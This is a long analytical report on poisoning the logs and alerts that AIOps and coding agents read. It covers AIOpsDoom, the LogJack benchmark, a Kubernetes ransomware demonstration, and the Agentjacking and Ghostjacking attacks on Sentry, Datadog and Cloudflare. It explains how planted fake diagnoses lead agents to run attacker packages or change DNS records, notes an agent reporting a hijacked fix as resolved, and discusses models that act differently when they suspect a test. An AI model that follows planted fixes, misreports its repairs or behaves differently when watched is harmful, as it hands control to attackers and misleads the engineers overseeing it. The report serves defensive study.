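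The amount of poisoned telemetry mattered less than how readable it was. The fuzzer produced 5.5 poisoned entries per 100 requests in the shop, about 22 in the hotel system and 75 in the social network, yet the attack succeeded more often in the shop than in the hotel system. When the attack failed in the shop, it was usually because the text never reached the agent, as the shop produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders cannot influence. Across all three applications, agents recognised an attack in only a few trials.

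The paper gives two different failure counts. The results for individual combinations contain 18 failures, which gives a success rate of exactly 90%. The breakdown of why attacks failed counts 20, with 13 in the hotel system instead of 11, which would put the success rate at 78% for the hotel system and 89% overall. The paper does not explain the difference. Koetzle and Pasquini report an average of 89.2% in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a summary on the RSA Conference website. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

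A bigger caveat is that the applications had no real fault. The only problem was the attacker's flood of bad requests, so the agents saw no evidence of a genuine fault that could have cast doubt on the planted explanation. During a real outage, an agent might find the true cause first, but a separate test without any attack suggests it might not. In that test, the Flash agent with GPT-4.1, which fell for 82% of the attacks, completed only half of its runs on genuine faults and failed all nine runs that asked it to analyse one. An agent that struggles to find causes may be more inclined to accept a planted one.

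### Why standard phrases failed and detectors saw nothing

The team first tried common prompt-injection phrases, which tell a model to ignore its instructions or play a character without rules. Pasquini told CyberWire that these hardly ever worked. For a formal comparison, the researchers collected ten such phrases from public sources, attached a harmful repair to each and planted them with the same tool. They tested them on the easiest target, the ReAct agent with GPT-4o on the social network, and switched off the model's external safeguards.

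None of the ten phrases worked in any run. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and sometimes recommended countermeasures, such as limiting requests from the suspicious addresses. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in the rest it ran out of actions. On the same target, the false diagnoses had succeeded in all 15 trials. A company's agent could therefore pass every test that uses well-known injection phrases and still be vulnerable to this attack.

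Injection detectors, separate classifiers that scan text for prompt injection, did little better. The researchers tested Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel, which came from academic research. Each checked every line of the system's output before the agent used it. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel missed 85%. None flagged a harmless line.

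Pasquini and colleagues give two reasons why detectors miss these planted sentences. Detectors look for text that tries to change a model's task, which a false diagnosis doesn't do, and developers train them mostly on ordinary prose rather than log entries. Koetzle and Pasquini add that the detectors work but were trained on attacks that look very different. Better training might help, but a detector that learned to flag these sentences could raise many false alarms. A sentence that names a cause and recommends an upgrade would be normal in a runbook or an engineer's notes, and is suspicious here mainly because it appears where a username belongs.

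### AIOpsShield: hiding what outsiders wrote

The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, uses that position. It finds every telemetry field that an outsider can write to and hides its contents from the agent, without trying to judge what the text means.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield runs the same crawler and fuzzer as the attack tool, but sends a harmless, unique marker string instead of a false diagnosis. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including versions with different capitalization or a common encoding. Outsiders could insert their own text wherever the marker appears. The company's engineers have the source code, so they can add parts of the application that the crawler missed.

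Next, AIOpsShield makes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. If the entry is free text, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, and labels those parts, for example as a time, an error code or a username. AIOpsShield treats any part that held the marker as untrusted. For entries in a structured format, such as JSON, the software derives the template directly and the model only supplies the labels.

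A pattern that fits only the marker would miss an attacker's text, which won't look like the marker. AIOpsShield therefore gives the model five copies of the entry, each with a different random string drawn from all printable characters, and has it write one pattern that matches them all. AIOpsShield tests the pattern and returns any errors to the model until the pattern works. The researchers still recommend that a person check the templates, because these tests cannot cover every input.

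AIOpsShield sits between the running agent and the telemetry. When the agent requests logs, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with neutral labels. A false diagnosis in the username field becomes something like "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that a single user caused forty errors, but not what that user typed. The original logs stay unchanged for engineers who need to read them.

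AIOpsShield's setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. This is a strong result, but the test was partly circular because the defence and the attack used the same crawler and fuzzer to find vulnerable fields. If these tools missed a field, the test could not reveal it. A patient attacker exploring the site by hand might find such a field, although the company can search more thoroughly because it can read its own code.

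Hiding data could also make the agent worse at its job. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 attempted twelve tasks involving real faults, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. Other faults do, such as a crash that happens only when a name is very long or contains an unusual character, and the neutral label would hide that clue.

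The defence can also fail when an application's logs have too little structure to fit any template. It covers only telemetry, so an attacker who can tamper with one of the agent's tools, or with another source the agent reads, can bypass it. Support tickets are especially hard to protect because the agent needs to read what the customer wrote, so AIOpsShield can't replace that text with a label.

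A new system may lack a defence even when its designers recognise the problem. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that starts investigating when somebody touches a decoy, a fake cloud resource left out as bait. The paper assumes that attackers can write part of the telemetry, including the names of stored files and the text a browser sends to identify itself, and argues that this assumption should become standard. It also warns that decoys increase the exposure. However, its comparison of systems lists the problem as identified but not yet mitigated in its own design.

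### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now several generations old, and the attack already succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the full AIOpsDoom evaluation on current models, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about agents companies might install today. Later experiments with different set-ups give some idea of what has changed.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four newer models as agents that respond to a break-in. The agent read logs, alerts and emails from a simulated attack, some of which contained planted text, and could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Each model handled 40 incidents, and the table shows how often it took an action involving something, such as a domain, that only the planted text had mentioned.

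| Model | Obvious override | Text fitted to the context | Complex or multilingual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Planted text that fit the situation again worked much better than a crude order. The rates are far below 90%, which suggests progress, but the two studies are hard to compare. They used different planted texts and counted success differently, and Barnes's agents were fighting an intruder rather than repairing a website. Results can also differ widely between models, as *LogJack* (2026) found when it tested eight.

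Barnes also found that the agents took at least one wrong action, such as isolating a healthy machine or blocking a legitimate domain, in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. This problem does not depend on planted instructions. The agents usually identified the real threat as well, but they took most of their actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target. If an agent acts this quickly, an attacker who only wants to cause an outage may not need very persuasive text.

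*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) reports tests in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Language models, including Gemini 4, decided which security alerts to dismiss as false alarms. They removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks they saw. Attackers raised that share by writing cover stories into fields they controlled. A cover story is similar to a false diagnosis, but it gives an innocent explanation for something suspicious instead of a false cause for a fault.

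Canale got better results by limiting the model's authority in advance. In the final design, a fixed rule sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached them whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge, and an attacker who adapted the cover stories could not get it to dismiss any of the seven they targeted. These samples are small, and the model dismissed four attacks in three new simulated environments.

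### A ransomware demonstration on Kubernetes

AIOpsDoom's trials end when the agent submits a harmful repair. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a demonstration that continued past that point, run by Straiker, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Straiker built an online shop for a fictional coffee company and ran it on Kubernetes, which runs applications in containers (isolated packages of software) across a group of machines. An agent on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, managed the shop and could change it without approval.

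The researchers began the attack with a failed login, entering a record formatted like a health alert in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for telemetry, in place of a username. In the record, they claimed that a network monitoring component had lost its connection and included three consistent readings as support. They also included a repair plan to start a new container from an enclosed specification, which the agent followed. One failed login was enough because the agent routinely reviewed recent failed logins.

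The new container had enough privileges to reach the machine it was running on. From there, the researchers encrypted the shop's files and replaced its front page with a ransom demand. The agent detected the outage and tried to restore the page, but a program the researchers had left behind kept putting the demand back for 20 minutes, then shut itself down as planned.

The demonstration is weak evidence about how easily such an agent can be fooled. It was one attack in a laboratory, and Straiker does not name the model. The agent's instructions described a failed login next to a record of an unavailable monitoring component, and told it to apply the remediation. The planted record matched those instructions exactly, so it took little to mislead the agent. Straiker reports that its own product detects the attack, but it tested this only on this demonstration.

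The demonstration is more useful for showing how much damage one bad repair can do. Arrucha blames the agent's configuration rather than Bedrock or the model. The agent could create any kind of container, Kubernetes had no rule against privileged ones, and nobody had to approve the change. AIOpsShield would probably have stopped this attack, since a username in a failed login is one of the fields its marker strings are designed to find. A Kubernetes rule against privileged containers would have blocked the escape to the machine even if the agent had acted on the planted record.

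## LogJack: eight models reading poisoned cloud logs

AIOpsDoom misled two OpenAI models in about 90% of trials, but other models react very differently to planted text. In April 2026, Harsh Shah tested eight models from seven developers on *LogJack*, a benchmark of poisoned cloud logs. One model ran the attacker's command in 86% of trials, and another never did. Shah works at Amazon but did the research independently.

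### The test

Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in real AWS resources, among realistic log entries and reports. Ten were harmless controls, and the other 32 each contained a command, typically presented as the fix for an error. The commands would give an account more permissions, send data to an outsider, change settings, create new resources, or run the attacker's own code on the machine (remote code execution). Some texts openly claimed to override the system, while others imitated operational notes and cited invented runbooks. The rest split the command across several lines or hid it in structured data.

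Seventeen of the 32 attack texts were in application logs, where outsiders can most easily get something recorded. The others were in error reports, build software output and records of account activity, which are usually harder for outsiders to reach. Because Shah put all the texts there directly, LogJack measures only what a model does after reading one. In AIOpsDoom, the attack also had to get its text into the telemetry from outside.

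Each model had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command instead of running it. It classified commands as dangerous if they matched fixed patterns, such as those for permission changes, access to passwords and keys, or deletions. Each trial ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns.

Shah gave the models three different sets of instructions. In the active condition, the model was told it was a debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The passive condition added an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes. In the encouraged condition, the model was told to use its tools and carry out any fix it identified. With five trials per text, each model ran 160 attack trials and 50 control trials in each condition, for a total of 5,040 trials across the eight models and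 three conditions.

The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the model issued any dangerous command, planted or not. The table shows both rates for the active condition, along with how often the model recognised the injection and how often it issued a dangerous command after reading a harmless control.

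| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Recognised the injection | Dangerous command on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
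| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

In the same condition, six of the eight models ran at least one of the commands meant to give the attacker remote code execution. Neither Claude model did so under any instructions.

### Dangerous commands the attacker did not write

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 31 of its 160 attack trials it issued dangerous commands that it had written itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault. Suppose a log entry claims that a service failed because its account lacks permissions, and gives a command to widen them. A model can ignore that command but believe the diagnosis, and write its own command to change the permissions. The attacker then gets part of the desired result even though the hijack rate stays at zero.

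Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in its 50 control trials on harmless logs, so the planted text very probably caused most of the 19.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, had an influence rate of 15.6%, slightly below its 18% on harmless logs. Apart from the planted commands it copied, it may simply have been quick to make changes.

An attacker's true success rate probably lies between the hijack rate and the influence rate. The hijack rate excludes planted commands that the model ran with one word changed, and those it would have run second if the trial had not already ended. The influence rate includes commands that match a dangerous pattern but might be reasonable repairs. Shah did not validate the patterns and suggests that a language model could judge the commands more reliably.

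### Recognising an attack and acting on it anyway

*LogJack* treats recognition and resistance as separate abilities, mainly because both Claude models often identified injections and still issued dangerous commands. The totals alone do not prove that both happened in the same trials. Sonnet recognised the attack in 115 of 160 trials and issued dangerous commands in 31, so the two could have happened in different trials. Comparing models gives better evidence that the abilities are separate. Opus recognised more attacks than Sonnet but ran planted commands more often, and Devstral avoided the planted command in 84% of trials while recognising only 10% of the injections.

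In the clearest example, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one text as suspicious, removed a web address that would have sent data to the attacker, and then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". The model seems to have treated the rest of the instruction as genuine, although all of it came from the attacker. An attacker might exploit this by adding an obviously malicious part for the model to remove.

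The style of the text strongly affected some models. GPT-4o did not follow an obvious override in any of five trials, but it ran the planted command in all five trials where the text cited an invented operating procedure. Devstral's explanation for one planted command was that the logs documented the resolution. Engineers do sometimes record solutions in incident reports, so a model has some reason to look for them there. But whether it should trust the text depends on who could have written it, and a reference to a procedure is no evidence of that unless the model can look the procedure up somewhere outsiders cannot write to.

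### Running commands from harmless logs

Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 control trials, which involved no attacker. Some of the controls were reports that described incidents engineers had already resolved and listed the steps they had taken. An agent that treats those steps as instructions may repeat a permission change or a restart that is no longer needed, which could cause an outage.

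Shah distinguishes between models that treat operational text as information and models that treat it as instructions. Llama belongs mostly to the second group, so it would be unreliable as an infrastructure agent even without an attack. Opus is harder to place, since it recognised most attacks but still issued dangerous commands in nine control trials. A company can test for this without writing attack texts by giving its agent old incident reports and checking whether it repeats the work they describe.

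### Telling the agent not to fix anything

The passive instruction reduced Gemini's hijack rate from 53.8% to 1.9% and GPT-4o's from 52.5% to zero. Opus and Qwen each ran a planted command once in 160 trials, and no model issued a dangerous command on the controls. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, including seven of the 30 trials that involved remote code execution, despite instructions not to execute any fix.

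A written instruction is therefore a useful precaution, but it cannot replace technical limits on what the agent may run. It also means giving up the automatic repair that many customers want. *LogJack* counted only commands, so a passive agent would still have scored zero if its report had repeated the attacker's fix for an engineer to carry out.

Encouraging the agent to act made most of the vulnerable models more likely to run injected commands. GPT-4o ran the remote-code commands in 28 of 30 trials instead of 22, and Kimi in 9 instead of 5. Llama ran them less often, in 19 trials instead of 29, and the paper doesn't explain why.

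### Why detectors missed text inside logs

During the trials, Shah ran everything the models read through injection detectors, which recorded their results but didn't block anything. Google's Model Armor caught none of the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which had missed every planted text in the AIOpsDoom tests, caught one, the most blatant override. An open-source classifier from the security company ProtectAI also caught one, but wrongly flagged a harmless control.

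Amazon's result is not comparable, because the guardrail in Amazon Bedrock does not inspect the results of tool calls. It never scanned the poisoned logs, so the test did not measure how well it would recognise them. If a customer relies on the guardrail to protect an agent that reads logs through tools, the poisoned text still reaches the agent.

The detectors caught the same attack texts when Shah presented them without the log formatting, though the paper gives no counts for this comparison. Since only the formatting changed, the timestamps, service names and error codes must have contributed to the failures. Shah calls this contextual camouflage, because a command in an error report looks like ordinary operations work.

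Extracting the free text from each log entry and scanning it separately might improve detection, but Shah did not test this, and it might raise false alarms. Scanning the agent's commands before they run worked somewhat better than scanning the logs, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns regardless of what led the model to issue them.

Even a detector that catches the attack can stop the agent from doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack on a small model, Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. An attacker could exploit this in logs by planting a line that the detector is sure to catch, which might get a whole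 batch thrown away, along with the evidence of the real fault.

Shah reported the Model Armor failure to Google's bug bounty programme. Google replied that ways around the safety guardrails in its AI products were out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google does act on some prompt injection problems, as it fixed the Gemini Cloud Assist flaw that Tenable reported, but its reply suggests that it does not consider a missed injection to be a security flaw in the detector. Customers would be wise to assume that some attacks will get past Model Armor. Shah also filed a report with Microsoft.

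### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker can usually send more than one failed request, so a low hijack rate may offer less protection than it seems to. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.6 was hijacked in 8.8% of trials. At that rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 37% with five independent attempts, about 60% with ten and 84% with twenty. Sonnet was not hijacked in any of its 160 trials, but its true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, the top of the 95% confidence interval in *LogJack*. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in thirty independent attempts is about 50%.

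But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. A model tends to react to the same text in the same way, as GPT-4o did when it resisted one text five times and obeyed another five times. Suppose three of the 32 texts always worked against Opus and the other 29 never did, a hijack rate of 9.4%. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it ten times would succeed only 9.4% of the time. If the attacker sent ten different texts, there would be a 69% chance that at least one worked.

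Ten differently worded attacks may also rely on far fewer than ten tricks. The researchers who ran the PromptGuard tests, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, studied two automated attack tools. According to Help Net Security, once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse it with new wording. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282, but by the researchers' measure, both found little that was new after an early point.

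The formula can overestimate the risk from repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. It is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, probably because the model resisted some of the attacks almost every time.

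If the agent reads all ten texts in a single investigation, they count as one attempt, and repetition can backfire, as it did when the Emerging Evaluations Project put several poisoned entries among ten logs. Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Opus recognised the injection in 80% of its trials, and an engineer who reads the first warning may block the sender before the third attempt. However, an attacker who can see the effects of each attempt can improve the text and make later attempts more likely to succeed.

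### How the newest models score

The models in LogJack are now at least several months old, and the best current models resist indirect prompt injection much better on public benchmarks. The most widely quoted results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security and collects attacks through public contests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed to resist some of the attacks.

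The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The July figures come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The December figures for the two Gemini models and Nemotron come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the one for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

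| Model | Published in 2026 | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | 94.3% |

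The July and December figures are probably not directly comparable, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the public record behind the December results, now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark. The Gemini models came first in December, with Anthropic's models close behind, but Opus 5 had a lower score in July than either Gemini model has now. The new version may well be harder.

Models still differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, and iAfrica reports that such models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. This matters for infrastructure agents because a company may prefer to run a model on its own machines to keep its logs private. Gray Swan (2026) works for AI labs but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's other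 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model had the worst injection score.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a model from autumn 2026, scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection in tests that OpenAI ran and published. The failure rate for indirect attacks was therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the rate for direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

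Safeguards around a model can lower the rate further. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time when Anthropic tested Opus 5 alone as a browser agent. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added safeguards that checked what the model read and checked risky actions before they ran.

These scores may not predict how a model treats a false error report in a cloud log. The July version of Gray Swan's benchmark covered coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and the same model can do very well in one setting and badly in another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6, which LogJack also tested, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8%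 for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. LogJack's 8.8% for the same model falls between the single-attempt results in those two settings.

Other attackers may also do better than a benchmark suggests. PromptArmor, an AI security company, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on long office tasks succeed even against Gemini 4 Carbon. In the study of automated attack tools, ready-made injections succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts against two small models that the researchers had hardened, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries exploited up to 10% of 40 known weak spots.

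The newest models are also more likely to suspect that they are in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with a customer's servers. This could affect LogJack results for these models, because all the planted commands use example.com, an address reserved for documentation, and a capable model could easily notice.

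## Poisoned alerts in Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare

Shah put LogJack's texts directly into AWS accounts and so did not show how an outsider would get them there. Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, showed in 2026 that this is easy with three widely used commercial products. It published an attack called Agentjacking in June and a broader set called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference in August. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it launched in June after its Agentjacking research, so the research also serves as advertising. All success rates below are Tenet's own measurements.

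Tenet mostly attacked coding agents: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These usually run on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions. A coding agent becomes an infrastructure agent when a developer connects it to a monitoring product through MCP.

### A fake error report in Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from applications. If a customer's web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report and a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies the customer's project. Anyone can find the key in the page's source code. Sentry's documentation describes this as safe, because the key lets people submit reports but not read them. That was reasonable when only people read the reports, since a stranger could do little more than waste their time with false ones.

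An attacker with the key has more control than AIOpsDoom had, because they can write the entire error report, including its formatting. AIOpsDoom had to provoke errors and rely on the application to log the right field. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a report with a fake "Resolution" section that looks just like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server. It then follows the fake resolution by downloading and running a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code where anyone can publish.

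The package runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read cloud keys, code repository access tokens and the addresses of private projects. Tenet's own package checked which credentials it could reach and sent back limited information about them, according to Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized*. A criminal's package could send the credentials themselves.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. They may not have treated the alert as untrusted, since it came from a tool the developer had chosen to connect. Firewalls and the security software on the developer's machine also missed the attack. Developers routinely install npm packages, and the agent was allowed to do the same, so no step broke a rule.

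### What the 85% and the "100+" count

Press reports on Agentjacking usually mention an 85% success rate and more than 100 organisations, but sources differ on whether the second number counts organisations or agents. Tenet's summary says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing", and that Tenet confirmed this at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* counts more than 100 organisations whose assistants ran the test code, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's chief executive, also counts organisations.

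The 85% success rate seems to be a separate result. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and mentions the 100 "real-world targets" separately. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) also gives 85% as the attack's success rate on coding agents.

The 85% is probably how often agents ran the code in Tenet's own tests, and the 100 are probably cases in which agents elsewhere ran it. The number of attempts behind the 100 is unknown. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys. If it had sent a fake report to all of them, 100 successes would be a rate of about 4%, but many of those organisations may not have connected an agent to Sentry, or may not have asked it about errors during the test. The 85% applies only to agents that had read the report.

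It is also unclear whether the organisations had agreed to take part. Propelex calls them "consenting", but Tenet's summary doesn't mention consent. Propelex also says that the test package labelled its messages as responsible disclosure, which makes most sense if the recipients weren't expecting them. If the organisations had not agreed, the count is better evidence about ordinary working conditions, but Tenet would have run its code on their computers without permission.

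### Cloudflare: a blocked request that still gets through

The Ghostjacking talk on 9 August extended the attack to two more platforms. One was Cloudflare, which filters out malicious requests before they reach a company's website. The attacker does not need a key for this version. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block, with the planted text in the User-Agent header, the field that Tenable's researchers used against Gemini Cloud Assist. Cloudflare blocks the request and records it, including the header.

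Tenet disguised the text as output from a security scanner, reporting a "finding" about the company's DNS records, which browsers and mail servers use to find the machines that handle a domain. An analyst then asks the agent to review the blocked requests, a routine task. In the demonstration, a Cursor agent had one connection for reading Cloudflare's records and another for changing settings. It read the finding and "patched" the DNS by changing one record and adding another, which let the attacker redirect the company's web and email traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

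The firewall blocked each of the attacker's requests, but it also recorded them. This gave the attacker a dependable way to get text to an agent, because security teams review blocked requests more closely than ordinary traffic. A stricter firewall wouldn't help, since it would block and record more requests.

An attacker who receives a company's email can do far more damage than defacing its website, because the attacker can request password resets from other services and many of them will email back a reset link.

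### Datadog: a fake urgent diagnostic

Datadog, a monitoring service, has the same weakness as Sentry. Customers put a public key, called a client token, in their web pages so that browsers can send logs to Datadog. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens in page source code and in the HTTP headers that servers send with each page.

With a token, an attacker can create a log entry that looks like an urgent diagnostic and contains a fake error and a supposed fix. An engineer asks the agent to check for errors, and the agent runs the fix. Tenet demonstrated this on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent downloaded and ran the attacker's package, which collected cloud credentials and other secrets from the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep them.

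The Sentry and Datadog attacks work only if the agent can run commands on a computer. The Cloudflare attack only requires the agent to change settings through Cloudflare's own interface, so a company that has blocked downloads and unknown programs may still be vulnerable to it.

### Seer: a planted fix becomes a finding

Sentry's AI agent, Seer, analyses errors and suggests causes. Tenet used Seer to pass the planted fix to another agent. In this version, the developer's Cursor agent queries Sentry about an error through MCP, and Seer reads the fake report and presents the attacker's resolution as its own finding. Cursor accepts the finding and runs the malicious package. Antipov (2026) adds in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* that the second agent does not need to see the original planted text.

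Seer's analysis obscures who wrote the fix. In the raw error report, the fix sits in a field that any website visitor can fill in, so a careful agent could treat it with suspicion. Seer then presents the same fix as the conclusion of Sentry's own AI, which the developer has good reason to consult. Instructing Cursor to distrust error messages may not help, because it is now reading Seer's analysis instead. An injection detector between the two agents would also have trouble catching the attack, since Seer is supposed to produce a diagnosis followed by a recommended fix.

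The attack did not require Seer to run anything. An engineer who reads Seer's advice may question why a crash report recommends an unknown package, but if the reader is another agent with permission to run commands, the recommendation may go unquestioned.

AIOpsShield's approach, which hides text that outsiders can write, would have to protect Seer as well as Cursor. Alternatively, Seer could label the source of each part of its diagnosis, so that the next agent could distinguish conclusions drawn from the code from text copied from the report. Tenet's demonstration shows that an attack can pass through both agents. The news reports give no success rate, so it is hard to say whether a second agent makes the attack more or less reliable. For example, Seer might sometimes drop the planted fix from its analysis, and the attack would then fail before reaching Cursor.

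### How many companies are exposed

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This claim seems to be based on figures given later in the article, which show that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. Antipov notes that these are the platforms' own customer figures. They do not show how many customers have connected an AI agent, let alone one that can change settings.

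The numbers in the coverage measure quite different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Those with a Sentry key that outsiders can find |
| More than 2,700 keys | Datadog client tokens found in public |
| 48 organisations | Those found with a possibly susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500 |
| More than 15,000 organisations | Tenet's extrapolation of how common such setups might be |
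| 42% and 48% of the Fortune 500 | Customers of Cloudflare and of Datadog |

The 48 organisations are the best evidence of exposure to the Cloudflare attack, because Tenet looked for the relevant agent connection. Six companies are 1.2% of the Fortune 500, but the true share is probably higher because most companies don't publish how they configure their agents. SC Media calls these setups only "potentially susceptible", and finding one does not show that an attack on it would work.

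The estimate of 15,000 is much weaker. According to Antipov, Tenet extrapolated it from 73 public items linked to 48 companies, apparently the same 48. The estimate is more than 300 times the number of companies found, and companies that discuss their agents in public may differ a lot from those that don't.

The number of findable Sentry and Datadog keys also overstates the danger, because both companies intend the keys to be public. A findable key shows that an outsider can submit text, but not whether an agent will read it. Propelex reports that 71 of the sites with usable Sentry keys were among the million most popular on the web, which suggests that most of the 2,388 organisations were small.

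Some accounts also mix up the platforms. Antipov says 2,700 organisations had a vulnerable Cloudflare setup, but SC Media and SecurityWeek give 2,700 as the number of Datadog keys. TechSpective writes that all three platforms accept reports through a public key, although the Cloudflare attack needs only a blocked request.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 failed here but not in LogJack

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, in the setup that Cloudflare recommends. In LogJack, the same model never ran a planted command. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

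| | LogJack | Tenet's Cloudflare test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 32 fixed texts, the same for all eight models | Text written for this platform and task |
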